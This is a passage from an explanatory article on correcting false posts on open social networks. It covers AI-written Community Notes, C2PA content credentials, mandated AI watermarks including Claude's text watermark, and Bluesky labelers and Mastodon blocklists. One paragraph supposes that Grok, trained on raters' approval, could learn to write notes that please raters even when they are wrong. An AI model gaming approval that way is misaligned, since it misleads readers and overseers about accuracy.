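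A high accuracy score also doesn't account for the falsehoods that never get a note. Columbia Journalism Review objects that notes fail on divisive topics because opposing raters often can't agree. Coleman replies that a correct note has little point if it won't inform anyone, and that showing one that many readers find unfair could reduce trust in all the others. Withholding such notes is reasonable for an argument about immigration. It is harder to defend for the polling-station photo if one camp has decided that the election office is lying, since voters who would have believed the note don't see it either.

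### Notes written by AI

In June 2025, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, co-written by members of X's team, proposed that language models write notes alongside people but that only people rate the notes. X adopted the idea in July. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported that X would clearly label the AI writers and tie each one to a separate account.

An early analysis by the Tow Center, described in Columbia Journalism Review, found that eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10% of the notes the public saw each day. Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, counted 1,143 notes from a single bot, Zesty Walnut Grackle, between 1 September and mid-November. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reported 27 enrolled AI accounts, 24 of them active.

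Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, studied 28 days of data on the interface through which outside programs fetch posts and submit notes. By June 2026, their own program, the Community Writer, was writing 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X went on to show. The number of notes shown per day, from human and AI writers combined, rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026.

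An AI writer must pass checks on its 50 latest trial notes before X gives it access. For example, at least 95% of them must have working links. X then sets a daily limit based on the writer's hit rate, which is the number of its notes rated helpful minus the number rated not helpful, as a share of all its recent notes. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500.

The Community Writer starts from posts that X users have flagged, either by requesting a note or by asking X's chatbot, Grok, whether a post is true. It then works through these steps:

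1. A statistical model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a successful note and drops most of the others.
2. Two versions of Grok search the web and X, and each drafts up to three notes or declines to write one.
3. Further models reject drafts that look unnecessary, poorly sourced or similar to earlier failures.
4. After submission, another model checks the incoming ratings every minute and withdraws notes that seem bound to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

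The program saves the volunteers a lot of work. Its notes received only 22% of all ratings, and 29% of those ratings went to notes that X later showed, compared with 17% of the ratings on notes by X's most successful contributors.

Miller and colleagues work for the company that runs both Community Notes and Grok, and they measured success by raters' approval. Li and Bakker, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran an independent test with their own AI writer between November 2025 and January 2026. The AI writer used Grok to gather evidence and an OpenAI model to write, and submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings.

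Raters on the left, in the center and on the right all rated the AI notes higher on average than human notes, by about ten percentage points among centrists. But X showed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this gap largely to timing. X gave AI writers a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes tended to arrive later and received fewer ratings, with a median of 22 against 51 for human notes.

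To remove that handicap, they recalculated the scores using only raters who had judged every note on a post. The AI notes still had a higher mean score, 0.21 against 0.18. The difference was small, and the shares of notes that would have been shown (2.4% and 1.9%) did not differ significantly.

Neither study checked whether the notes were true, but Li and Bakker found that the AI notes cited somewhat more reliable sources. Raters who had reservations about a note were about as likely to call it incorrect whether a person or the AI had written it. They were more likely to say that a post didn't need a note when the AI had written the note, often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

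Raters' approval is also a weaker sign of accuracy for AI writers than for human volunteers. The Community Writer includes a version of Grok trained by its makers on what raters had found helpful. This training could teach a model to find the right facts, but it could also teach it to write calmly and cite Reuters, which would please raters even when the note was wrong. Repeating the JAMA study with AI-written notes would help settle this.

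The results are least encouraging for AI fabrications. Li and Bakker's AI writer had little or no advantage over human authors on posts about AI-generated content. It could look at images but had no reverse image search and no tool for detecting the invisible watermarks that some generators add. The Community Writer checks for images taken out of context by requiring the cited source to contain exactly the same picture. That works for an old photo with a new caption, but an AI-generated photo of a burning school has no earlier original. The writer would need other evidence, such as a statement from the election office or a recent picture of the intact building.

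AI writers also complicate the claim that no owner decides what is true. Indicator complained in May 2026 that power over the notes had passed to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers", and a month later the company's own program was writing more than half of the notes shown. Its makers reply that users choose which posts it addresses by requesting notes, and that human raters can reject any note. This is true, but 42% of the posts that had a helpful note in June had notes only from AI, so raters of those posts could choose only between the AI's account and no note.

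### What an open network would have to supply

X provides four things that an open network would need to find elsewhere: a shared log of ratings, a scorer whose results people accept, enough raters from different camps, and clients that display the notes.

The AT Protocol could handle the log fairly easily. A rating could be a signed record in the rater's repository, and any scorer could collect the records from the firehose. On Nostr a rating could be an event, but scorers that read different relays would have different ratings and might reach different results. Mastodon has no common stream, so instances would have to agree to send their users' ratings to a scorer.

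A public log would give contributors less privacy than X does. In X's pilot, contributors worked under their own names, and Baxter and colleagues learned that many were uncomfortable having their names attached to a note on, for example, a president's post. X switched to pseudonyms. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research that found contributors then wrote more often and their notes became more neutral and of better quality. On the AT Protocol, anyone could see how a given account had rated every note. Raters could use separate accounts to protect their privacy, but a scorer would struggle to distinguish a volunteer who had done this from one person with a hundred accounts.

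The scorer's code is free, so the main difficulty is agreeing on how to run it. Somebody has to choose the thresholds and decide which raters to exclude, and small technical choices can change the outcome. Where groups of raters seldom rate the same notes, the model can place a group on one side of the axis in one run and on the other side in the next. X's code deals with this by fitting the model to a selected group of users first, then adding everybody else. An open network would have to find such a group and persuade people that the selection was fair.

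The shortage of raters is probably the hardest problem. Miller and colleagues found that a note effectively needs at least ten ratings before X will show it. Even on X, 54% of the notes still awaiting a decision had fewer than ten. Goyal and colleagues report that X's contributors made 45 million ratings of 365,000 notes in the six months before the 2024 US election, or about 123 per note. Bluesky has only a small fraction as many users to draw on.

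AI writers can't fill this gap because they supply notes, not ratings, and if anything they would increase the demand for raters. A better scoring model could help a little. Goyal and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose past ratings, adjusted for viewpoint, match the quality scores derived from everyone's ratings. On heavily rated notes, their version needed 26 to 40% fewer ratings to be as accurate as X's model. Even with that saving, a network with a few hundred active raters could judge only a handful of notes a day.

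Volunteers can also lose interest. Indicator reported that the number of people who wrote at least one note in a given month fell by 8.4% as the program shrank in 2025, although the number writing in Japanese grew.

Finally, the notes have to appear where people read. On Bluesky, this depends largely on whether the company displays them in its own app.

### Attempts so far

*Bluenotes*, a modified copy of the Bluesky app, came closest to putting X's system on an open network. Its guide for beta testers describes a feature "that works just like Twitter/X's Community Notes". Users could log in with an existing Bluesky account and see their usual feeds with notes added. Only people who install the app see the notes, and the pool of raters is limited to those willing to switch apps. It is unclear whether *Bluenotes* has moved beyond the test phase or attracted enough raters for bridging to work.

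Open Notes, a newer project, brings a similar system to Discord, a chat service made up of separate servers. Product Hunt's *Open Notes for Discord* (2026) describes it as a beta launched on 11 February 2026. People write notes that add context, with AI help if they wish, and server members review and vote on each note before it appears.

Discord belongs to one company and is not an open network, but Open Notes is open source and its makers want it to work anywhere. The project uses X's algorithm, though a co-founder writing as anateus concedes in *Show HN* that it "doesn't really kick in until you've got some scale". A new community would therefore have to start with something simpler, such as a plain vote, which has the weakness that led X to abandon its 84% rule.

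On Nostr, the nearest equivalent is a proposal to reuse reports. By default, the client Amethyst hides posts reported by people the reader follows, and some users have suggested showing these posts with a note instead. This would need no central scorer or large pool of raters, but it would count only the opinions of people the reader chose to follow, which is almost the opposite of bridging. Mastodon appears to have no comparable system in general use.

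### Bridging on a network that leans one way

Even with enough raters, Bluesky might lack opposing political camps. The limited evidence on its users' politics fits the leftward lean in the 2024 link counts. The Berkman Klein Center's list of press coverage includes a November 2024 headline from The Hill about Democrats leaving X for Bluesky.

The bridging algorithm would still run on such a network. Baxter and colleagues stress that it has no built-in political axis and uses only people's past ratings of notes. On Bluesky it would identify whatever disagreement divided raters most, perhaps one between moderates and radicals or one over the use of AI in art. A note would then need support from both sides of that disagreement, but not from conservatives, who would be nearly absent.

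The scorer cannot detect a bias that all its raters share. For example, a note might be wrong but flatter almost everyone on the network. If two rival groups of Bluesky users each give it 0.9, then with the same settings as before, its intercept is 0.5 and clients show it. If the ratings also included an opposing camp that gave the note 0, with all the Bluesky raters at +1 and the opposing camp at −1, the intercept would drop to 0.05 and the note would stay hidden. Baxter makes a similar point about topics on which everybody agrees, where raters will approve a note even if its writing or its source is not quite as good.

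The two networks differ less in their failures to correct fabrications. If a fabrication pleases most Bluesky users, they may reject an accurate note about it, but the same camp could also block the note on X by refusing to agree. A fabrication that appeals only to the camp absent from Bluesky would be easy to correct there, though few Bluesky users would have believed it anyway.

The polling-station photo should be one of the easier cases. Baxter and colleagues observe that people who disagree on most things can still agree on notes about concrete matters, such as whether a video shows the current conflict or an older one. Whether a school is on fire is just as concrete, so moderates and radicals on Bluesky would have little reason to disagree about it. Ten of them could be enough to get the note shown if a scorer adopted X's minimum and clients displayed its results.

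## The case for signed provenance

Provenance is a record of where a file came from and how it has changed since. Its supporters want cameras, editing programs and newsrooms to sign whatever they produce, so that readers could check where a picture came from and give little credit to one of unknown origin. A client can check a digital signature in a fraction of a second without asking anybody, while a note under the photo of the burning polling station needs perhaps ten raters to find the photo, look into it and vote. With signatures, no moderator would have to remove the photo, and rival camps would not have to agree about it.

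The idea suits open networks because a client can verify a signed picture, like a signed post, whichever server delivers it.

### Who signed a post

The signatures on Nostr and AT Protocol posts show only which key published a post, not whether the attached picture came from a camera or a generator.

Sometimes the signature doesn't cover the picture. A Nostr post usually contains the web address of an image, so whoever hosts the image could replace it later unless the author adds a hash (a short digital fingerprint of the file). A post on the AT Protocol contains the image's hash, which would expose the swap. On Mastodon, readers mostly rely on the author's instance to deliver authentic posts.

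A key is a long number, and readers want a name. Bluesky offers two ways to connect a key to a name. A user who controls a web domain can adopt it as a username, and any client can check the link. Bluesky counted over 309,000 such accounts at the end of 2025, or about 0.7% of its users. The company also introduced badges that year, after many users asked for centralized verification. By December, 4,327 accounts had one, or about one in 9,600.

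Bluesky's staff had verified 3,567 of these accounts, and outside organizations had verified 777. These figures exceed the total by 17, possibly because some accounts appear in both. The outside organizations, which Bluesky calls Trusted Verifiers, include CNN, the European Commission and the City of Toronto. Each can verify accounts in its own field. A newspaper, for example, can verify its reporters.

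These checks are more useful for verifying the correction than for exposing the fabrication. Almost no accounts have a badge, so the lack of one on the account that posted the burning school is weak evidence of a fake. But if the election office replies from an account named after its official domain, a voter can confirm that the denial came from the office, whichever client or relay delivered it.

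There are two obvious ways around this. A forger can buy an official-sounding domain, which will pass the domain check because the forger does control it. Someone can also steal an account, as hijackers did with the academic Gilbert's, and gain its name, reputation and ability to sign.

### Inside a Content Credential

Signing the picture itself requires a different system. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for attaching signed provenance records, called Content Credentials, to images, video, audio and documents. Version 2.3 of its technical specification gives the full procedure (C2PA, 2026), and the coalition's explainer for the newer version 2.4 describes the same basic design.

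Suppose a voter outside the undamaged school takes a photo with a phone that supports the standard. The camera software then does the following:

1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the file. According to C2PA's implementation guidance, at least one must record whether the software created the file or opened an existing one. A new picture also needs a source type, such as a camera or a generative model. Other assertions can give the camera model or the location.
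2. It computes a hash of the image and stores it in another assertion. The calculation skips the part of the file that will hold the record.
3. It lists all the assertions, with a hash of each, in a document called the claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key.
5. It attaches a certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms whose key this is. For a phone photo, the signer is normally the hardware or software, not the voter.
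6. It can obtain a time-stamp from a separate authority, so that clients can still verify the signature after the certificate expires.

In symbols, if H is the hash function, k is the private key and a₁ to aₙ are the assertions, then

h = H(image), with h stored in one of the assertions

claim = H(a₁), H(a₂), …, H(aₙ)

signature = Sign(k, claim)

If a forger adds flames to the image of the school, the image no longer matches its hash, h. If the forger also replaces h, the assertion containing it no longer matches the assertion's hash in the claim. Updating that hash in the claim breaks the signature, and only the holder of the signing key, k, can make a new one.

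The forger can still sign the altered picture with a different key. To guard against this, the client checks whether the signer's certificate leads back to a certificate authority on a trust list, which names the authorities whose signers it should accept. The specification calls a record "valid" if its signature checks out and the certificate had not expired or been revoked. It calls the record "trusted" only if the certificate also passes the test against the list, so a forger who makes their own certificate can produce a valid record but not a trusted one.

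A trusted record can still contain statements the signer takes no responsibility for. The specification separates the signer's own assertions from those the software only gathered, such as text a person typed in. A caption reading "Polling station on fire, 7:40" would be a gathered assertion. The signature protects the caption from later changes, but the signer does not vouch for what it says. The same is true of a location in the photo's ordinary metadata, unless the signer has copied it into one of its own assertions.

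A newspaper may want to put its name to a picture as well. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* describes an extension that lets a named person or organization sign a chosen set of assertions. That signature is separate from the camera's, so a client could trust one and not the other.

### Who keeps the trust list

Somebody has to decide which authorities belong on the list, and on an open network this looks like the central power the network was meant to avoid. World Privacy Forum describes the C2PA trust model as a process in which certified authorities decide whether signals are valid or fully trusted. In a white paper, C2PA (2025) describes one list for signers and another for time-stamping authorities, both tied to its Conformance Program.

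The coalition's supporters see the program as a strength. *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, from the Content Authenticity Initiative, credits it with making products behave consistently, so that one company's software can read another's records. A list with no entry requirements would be useless, since any forger could join.

The specification also allows more choice than the objection implies. A client must include C2PA's list, but it should let users add their own authorities, and it may offer a private "address book" of individual signers, which must be empty at first. A Nostr client could therefore accept signatures from a local newspaper that has never dealt with C2PA. C2PA still has limited power, much like Bluesky's built-in moderation, because most people will keep the default list, and a small camera maker or independent developer not covered by it will look suspicious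 to them.

### Four photos of a fire

What a reader can learn from signed provenance depends on the case. The table compares four photos, each captioned "Polling station on fire this morning".

| Photo | What the client finds | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Signed, and the fire is real | A trusted record from a camera | A camera took this picture and nobody has altered the file since |
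| Signed, and the fire is AI-made | A trusted record from an image generator | The picture is synthetic and therefore no evidence of a fire |
| Unsigned, and the fire is real | No record | Nothing about the picture's origin |
| Unsigned, and the fire is AI-made | No record | Nothing about the picture's origin |

A signed fake is easy to identify only if the forger leaves the generator's record in place. A more careful forger could display the AI-made picture on a good screen and photograph it with a signing camera, which would give the new file a genuine camera record. The forger could also photograph a real fire in another town and lie in the caption. Miscaptioned pictures are the most common kind of misleading image in the X data. C2PA states that provenance alone can't show whether content is true.

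For the unsigned photos, the question is whether the missing record should count against them. C2PA's own answer to "Should I distrust media without Content Credentials?" is "Maybe", and a little arithmetic shows why. The absence of a record multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by

P(no record | fake) / P(no record | authentic)

*C2PA content credentials* reports that 15 of the 6,845 images IPTC's crawler collected in mid-2026, or 0.22%, had a signed provenance record. If authentic photos have records at about that rate, then even if no fake ever had one, a fake would be only 1.002 times as likely as an authentic photo to lack a record. A reader who gave odds of 1 to 10 that a photo was fake would have no reason to change them on finding no record. If 90% of authentic photos had records and fakes still had none, a fake would be 10 times as likely to lack one, and the reader's odds would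 become even.

The claim that people will be able to recognize authentic material by its signed record therefore holds only if nearly everyone adopts signing. For now, a record is informative, but people can infer almost nothing about material that lacks one.

### What happens to credentials on upload

A provenance record can help only if it stays with the file, and on the large platforms it often doesn't. The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with a Content Credential to eight of them, and all eight removed the credential. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to open.

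A platform may also read a record, show a label and then discard the record, so Indicator tested the labels separately. *Tech platforms fail to label AI content* found that Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube correctly labeled 169 of 516 AI-made posts in October 2025. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with over 200 new images and videos, and *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports improvement on every platform except Instagram. LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images.

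Many of the failures happened because companies had not coordinated. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* explains that Google and OpenAI both put the AI tag inside a C2PA record, but they use different versions of the standard, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's. Meta's generator puts the same tag in ordinary photo metadata, which LinkedIn ignored. Instagram, which Meta owns, seems to read ordinary metadata and ignore C2PA.

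All of these platforms have a central operator and plenty of engineers. No comparable test of Mastodon or Bluesky appears to exist, and it is unclear which Nostr clients, if any, display Content Credentials. The problem could easily be worse on these networks, since a picture may pass through several independently developed programs, any of which could drop the record. Supporting the standard also takes work for volunteers. Wagner (2025), who added it to Forensically, a browser tool for examining images, found that one component of the software library alone came to 5.4 megabytes. He advises taking the signatures his own tool displays "with a big pinch of salt". At Wikimedia Commons, the volunteer-run media library, a request to display the records was still open in mid-2026 (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Display C2PA metadata when available on photos uploaded to Wikimedia Commons*).

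Users can remove a provenance record by accident. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a quick test with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, in which the site's download button kept the credential but the browser's "Save as" command did not. Taking a screenshot also removes the credential.

Some of this is easy to fix. Cloudflare's *Preserve Content Credentials* documents a setting for websites that use the company's image-resizing service. Cloudflare discards an image's existing record unless this setting is on, in which case it keeps the record and signs an entry for its own changes. The administrator of a Mastodon instance could adopt software that works the same way, but it would only preserve records for images that pass through that instance.

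C2PA's answer to deliberate removal is to make the record recoverable. It describes two methods, and both need a copy of the record in an online repository:

- An invisible watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels. It can contain a reference to the stored record, which a client reads and looks up.
- A fingerprint is a summary of how the picture looks, so nothing has to be added to the file. The client computes it from the copy in front of it and searches the repository for a close match.

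Watermarks and fingerprints can both survive resizing, which the ordinary hash cannot, because resizing changes the underlying data. But they are less precise. A fingerprint also matches near duplicates, which may include a forger's edited version. The specification therefore forbids using a watermark or fingerprint in place of the hash. If a client recovers the record of the intact school from a picture that shows it in flames, the reader still has to compare the picture with the original, perhaps using the small preview in the record.

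On an open network, somebody also has to run the repository, and clients have to know which one to query. The repository's operator can see from each request that someone is looking at a particular picture. Wagner disabled remotely stored records in Forensically because their owners could use them to track viewers.

### Marks required by law

Another approach is to mark AI output, which is now compulsory in the EU. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect it as artificial. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks* reports that systems already on the market had until 2 December, so both deadlines have passed. Content from before August needs no mark. A voluntary code of practice sets out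 how to comply. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*, the transparency rules also apply to businesses that use the tools.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same August day for providers with at least a million users. The California State Assembly describes a wider plan to label AI content as fake and much real content as real, and to display both labels prominently online.

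Whoever provides the generator must mark its output, so marking needs no cooperation from a relay or an instance. But a mark helps a reader only if software can find it. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes an August 2026 test of thirteen companies, carried out with the human rights group WITNESS. Seven appeared to have no public detector for their own content. Of the others, only one had a detector that recognized all the images from its own generator. A reader who doesn't know where the polling-station photo came from would have to try the detectors one by one.

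Watermarks in images can be durable, though. In five tests by NewsGuard, Google's chatbot Gemini identified pictures from Google's image generator every time, even after the testers had removed the watermarks. The sample is tiny, but the result is better than metadata achieved on any of the eight platforms in the Post's test.

The most serious weakness is that a forger can use a generator that does not add marks. Some models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them at home. The developer may have included a watermark, but whoever runs the model controls the software around it and can switch the watermark off. Laws aimed at providers will not change the behavior of someone already trying to mislead voters.

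Supporters can reply that this is a reason to sign authentic pictures, because a real photo's signature works just as well whatever tools the forger has. They are right, but the 0.22% figure still applies. Marking AI output will mostly catch people who are careless or not trying to deceive anyone. It could still reduce fabrications that spread by accident, such as a joke picture that another user reposts as news.

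### A watermark for text

Copying a paragraph leaves the file's metadata behind, and text has no pixels in which to hide a watermark. In August 2026, Anthropic began watermarking the word choices of its AI model Claude. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a language model often has several suitable next words and uses a random number to choose among them. The watermark replaces that number with one calculated from a secret key and the few preceding words. The choice still looks random to a reader, but someone with the key can check whether the words fit the calculated numbers.

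Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. A proposal that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson made in 2022 belongs to the same family and has simpler mathematics. For each candidate word w with probability p, the key and the preceding words yield a number r between 0 and 1. The program writes the word with the highest value of

r^(1/p)

Suppose the next word in a sentence about the weather could be "overcast" (p = 0.6, r = 0.5) or "grey" (p = 0.4, r = 0.9). The program writes "grey" because its value of r^(1/p) is higher, at 0.77 against 0.31. Over many sentences, each word still appears as often as its probability requires. To test a text, the holder of the key recalculates r for every word and adds up −ln(1 − r). Ordinary text averages 1 per word, while watermarked text averages more because the program favors words with a high r. In this example, "grey" contributes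 2.3. Where only one word is possible, as in a book's title, r can't influence the choice, so that word provides no evidence of a watermark.

Short posts are hard to test for a watermark. Suppose watermarked text averages 1.3 per word. A 400-word article would then score about 520, which ordinary text of that length would reach by chance less than once in ten million times. A 50-word post, about as long as Bluesky allows, would score 65, but so would roughly one in forty ordinary posts of that length. Bluesky users write about 25 million posts a week. If all of them were 50 words long and written by people, a filter that flagged every post scoring 65 or more would wrongly flag about 600,000 a week. A stricter filter would miss many of the posts that Claude wrote.

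Critics have raised other objections. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) cites Anthropic's own warning that the detector may flag human writing that Claude has only proofread or translated. Anthropic replies that the watermark exists only in the words Claude chose, so the detector will seldom flag a text for a few corrected commas. A translation is more likely to be flagged because Claude chooses every word. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude's text* notes that users get no visible label and can't turn the watermark off. CREATe, a British research center for copyright law, reports that a developer, Guillaume Meyer, has released a tool that he says removes the watermark. Anthropic concedes that a complete rewrite also removes it.

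Most people also can't use the detector. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says fact-checkers, media organizations, researchers and some others can apply for access to a private preview. A client on an open network can't simply include watermark detection the way it can include signature verification. Publishing the key would let anyone detect the watermark, but it would also help people remove or imitate it.

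The larger problem for correcting falsehoods is that the watermark doesn't distinguish true from false. A voter who speaks little English might ask Claude to translate "I am outside the school and there is no fire". Her post would carry the watermark, while a lie typed by hand would not. If a client showed the watermark as a warning, some readers might trust her accurate post less. A fact-checker can still use the watermark as a lead, for example to check whether forty accounts claiming to be local residents are posting text from the same model.

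### Anonymous witnesses

Signed provenance can also endanger the people who supply the best evidence. A signed photo of police violence or ballot fraud may contain the time, the place and details of the camera, and the signature makes these hard to deny. Anyone who can match the camera to its owner can identify the witness.

C2PA replies that its core standard doesn't require anyone's name, and that people can remove sensitive assertions. Its explainer gives the example of a human rights defender who films police violence and sends the footage to an organization. The organization redacts the details that would identify the defender and signs the edited version. The new record shows that something has been removed, and viewers can decide whether they trust the organization.

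That works for a witness who knows such an organization and has time to contact it. Others can post a screenshot of the photo, which leaves out the record. Today they lose little credibility by doing so, because hardly any authentic photo has a record. If 90% of authentic photos had one, a missing record would multiply a reader's odds that the photo is fake by ten. A poll worker who photographs officials turning voters away, and deletes the record for fear of losing her job, would then look much like the forger with the burning school.

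## The case for filters each reader chooses

A reader who sees a signed photo still has to decide whether to believe it, and most people have neither the time nor the knowledge to investigate. Supporters of reader-chosen filters would let each person delegate that decision. The reader picks a fact-checking group, a few friends or a software developer, and the reader's client applies their judgments to the posts it displays. The posts themselves stay on the network. A reader who picked a local fact-checker would see a warning on the photo of the burning polling station, but the photo would appear as posted to anyone who hadn't picked a filter.

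### The argument for leaving the choice to readers

The best-known statement of the idea is Mike Masnick's 2019 essay "Protocols, Not Platforms". Masnick founded the technology blog Techdirt and joined Bluesky's board in 2024. He observed that some people want the large platforms to remove more and others want them to remove less, so no single policy can satisfy everyone. He proposed a return to open protocols, on which many companies and groups would compete to offer apps and filters. Anyone who looked for a false post could still find it, but few people would see it if most readers chose filters that blocked it.

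Bluesky calls its version "stackable moderation" because readers can add independent labelers on top of the company's own. When it offered grants to people who run labelers, Bluesky said that "no single company can get online safety right" for every country and culture. Its developers also wanted to separate moderation from hosting. On Mastodon the same administrator does both, and Bluesky argues that people with local expertise may not have the technical skill to run a server.

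Tech Policy Press' *Composable Moderation May Protect Bluesky from Political Pressure* adds a political argument, that governments and interest groups can concentrate on one company if it sets the rules for a whole network. An official who wanted to suppress a genuine photo of ballot fraud would find it much harder to pressure dozens of labelers in different countries. Nostr's developers go further than Bluesky's. They let relay operators refuse posts but leave almost all other filtering to readers and their clients.

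The case is stronger for falsehoods than for pornography, because people who disagree about what is true often also disagree about who should judge it. Mistakes also do less harm. If a labeler wrongly marks a true report as false, only its subscribers see the mark, and they can unsubscribe. Bluesky seems willing to leave judging what is true to others. In its transparency report for 2025, it says it uses automation mainly against spammers and other bad-faith accounts "rather than attempting to adjudicate speech".

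### What a label can do

According to the AT Protocol documentation, a label has three main parts: the account that issued it, the post or account it applies to, and a value, a short string much like a hashtag. This leaves little room for an explanation. A labeler could mark the polling-station photo "false", but a reader would probably have to look for a reply or a linked article to learn that the school was open and how anybody knew.

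A reader can choose hiding, a warning or a badge for each kind of label, but only the warning and the badge are corrections in the sense used here. A voter whose client hides the photo won't be fooled by it on Bluesky, but she won't learn that it is fake, and she may believe it when her brother sends her a copy on WhatsApp.

Kleppmann and colleagues note that some of Bluesky's filters apply regardless of the user's preferences. They also describe custom feeds, a form of filtering in which an operator selects posts worth reading instead of marking bad ones. A local newspaper could run a feed of checked election news, and its readers would not see the fake unless they looked at another feed.

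### How well Bluesky's own labeler works

Anyone thinking of starting a labeler for falsehoods can learn from the one that nearly every Bluesky user already has. Singh and colleagues audited its 10.6 million post labels from 2025 and measured how long each took to appear. They also judged samples of posts by hand to estimate precision, the share of labeled posts that were unsafe.

| Label | Posts labeled | Median delay | Precision |
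|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 7,360,828 | 5.5 seconds | 1.00 |
| Sexual | 2,243,593 | 6.2 seconds | 0.86 |
| Graphic media | 93,788 | 4.9 seconds | 0.80 |
| Threat | 11,640 | 10.8 days | 0.89 |
| Intolerant | 38,021 | 13.0 days | 0.67 |
| Rude | 219,712 | 8.4 days | 0.51 |

Labels take seconds when software applies them and days when people do. In a sample of 1,000 labeled posts spread evenly over nine kinds of harm, 83.7% of the labels were correct. The sample gives rare labels as much weight as common ones, so it understates how often a typical label is right. Weighting each kind by its frequency would raise the figure to about 95%, mostly because the labeler is so reliable on pornography.

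Recall, the share of unsafe posts that the labeler catches, was much lower. Singh and colleagues took 1,000 random posts from the network and judged 27 unsafe. The labeler had marked six of those, for a recall of 0.222. With so few unsafe posts, the true value could plausibly be from 0.11 to 0.41. All six had labels that software applies. The labeler caught none of the 17 posts that needed a human moderator, presumably because moderators mostly look at what users report.

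A label for false claims would have more in common with "rude" or "intolerant" than with "pornography". Software from an outside company, Hive, scores every image uploaded to Bluesky for about a hundred visual features. Bluesky's published rules turn high scores into labels, so an image with a self-harm score of at least 0.96 gets the self-harm label. These scores can't show that a polling station is not on fire, so somebody has to check, and none of the 13 label values in the audit is for recording what they find.

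It is hard to tell how many people want such a label. Bluesky's users filed 4.36 million reports under "misleading" in 2025, more than in any other category, but that category includes spam, which accounted for 2.49 million of them. Bots and impersonation accounted for about 77,000 more. The company doesn't break down the remaining 1.8 million and gives no figure for false claims.

### Independent labelers and their audience

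Other people have tried to fill the gap. *Open or Blocked Skies?* counted 307 active labelers in all. By April 2025, the community-run ones had issued 34.5 million labels, nearly three times as many as the official ones. Few of them seem to deal with fabrications or false claims, and those that do define their task differently.

The volunteer-run AI Imagery Labeler marks images created or modified with AI. That would include the polling-station photo, but also a cartoon of a cat in a spacesuit. A reader who saw the same badge on both would learn how the photo was made, which is useful, but might not realize that anyone was trying to deceive her. Blacksky, a group of services for Black users of the AT Protocol, has a "Synthetic Media" category that comes much closer to describing AI fabrications, because it covers artificial content made to look real.

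News Detective judges the claim itself. Volunteers investigate a post in public, and professional fact-checkers decide which of their findings are good enough to publish, with an explanation and sources. It was one of the first three labelers to receive a $500 grant from Bluesky's $10,000 fund. According to Bluesky's *Labeling Services Microgrants*, the company was no longer taking applications as of 2025.

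Nobody appears to have published subscriber numbers for any of these labelers. The AT Protocol keeps a user's choice of labelers private, so outsiders can't count subscribers. The nearest available guide is blocklist subscriptions, which are public. *Open or Blocked Skies?* found that 2.52% of Bluesky's users subscribed to at least one blocklist. The most popular list had 379,036 subscribers. Four of the top fifteen, which target AI-generated content, cryptocurrency or Nazi symbols, had 230,107 between them. So some users want filters against AI content, though many of these subscribers may simply dislike AI art.

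Most readers who subscribe to blocklists evidently don't check what the lists do. The hundred most popular lists were created by 79 people and account for two thirds of all subscribers. A list's owner can add accounts at any time, and subscribers' clients block them automatically. Nearly a third of the listed accounts had never posted anything, and some of those were on lists meant to stop spam.

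### Blocklists on Mastodon

On Mastodon, administrators choose most of the filters. They can block whole instances, and many start from a list that others have compiled. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues compared five shared lists and interviewed twelve people, nearly all of them moderators, for *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (2025). One list, Seirdy Tier-0, includes an instance only if it appears on at least 15 of 27 source lists. A tool called FediCheck can apply another list to an instance automatically.

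Zhang and colleagues examined 1,807 instances with at least ten active users. Of these, 364 published their blocklists, and 169 of those gave reasons. Fifty cited misinformation and 118 cited spam. Misinformation is therefore a familiar reason for blocking, though instances that don't publish a list may have different priorities.

These blocks are too coarse to correct a single falsehood. One moderator used the term "borderline case" for a member of another instance who accidentally shares misinformation, which was serious enough for action against that member but not against the whole instance. Two others wanted to block mastodon.social for poor moderation, but this would have cut their own users off from a large part of the network. If the polling-station photo spread from there, an administrator would have to deal with its copies one by one.

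Blocks can also keep corrections out. In *On the Effects of Decentralized Moderation on Network Robustness and Information Diffusion*, Arregui-García, La Cava and colleagues (2026) simulated how a message travels among 5,413 Mastodon instances, using real data on follows and a year of blocks up to July 2024. They divided the instances into a minority that issued blocks and a majority that mostly received them. An instance that has the message passes it to each neighbor in its own group with probability β. The message reaches an instance in the other group only if more than a threshold share, T, of that instance's neighbors already have it.

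With β = 1, a message from a blocking instance reached about 96% of the blocking group, while a message from a blocked instance reached about 80% of the blocked group. As T rose, messages from the blocked group to the blocking group stopped getting through before those going the other way did, as an administrator would hope. The blocks also limited the blocking group's own reach. When Arregui-García and colleagues turned them into ordinary connections, that group became even better at getting its messages out.

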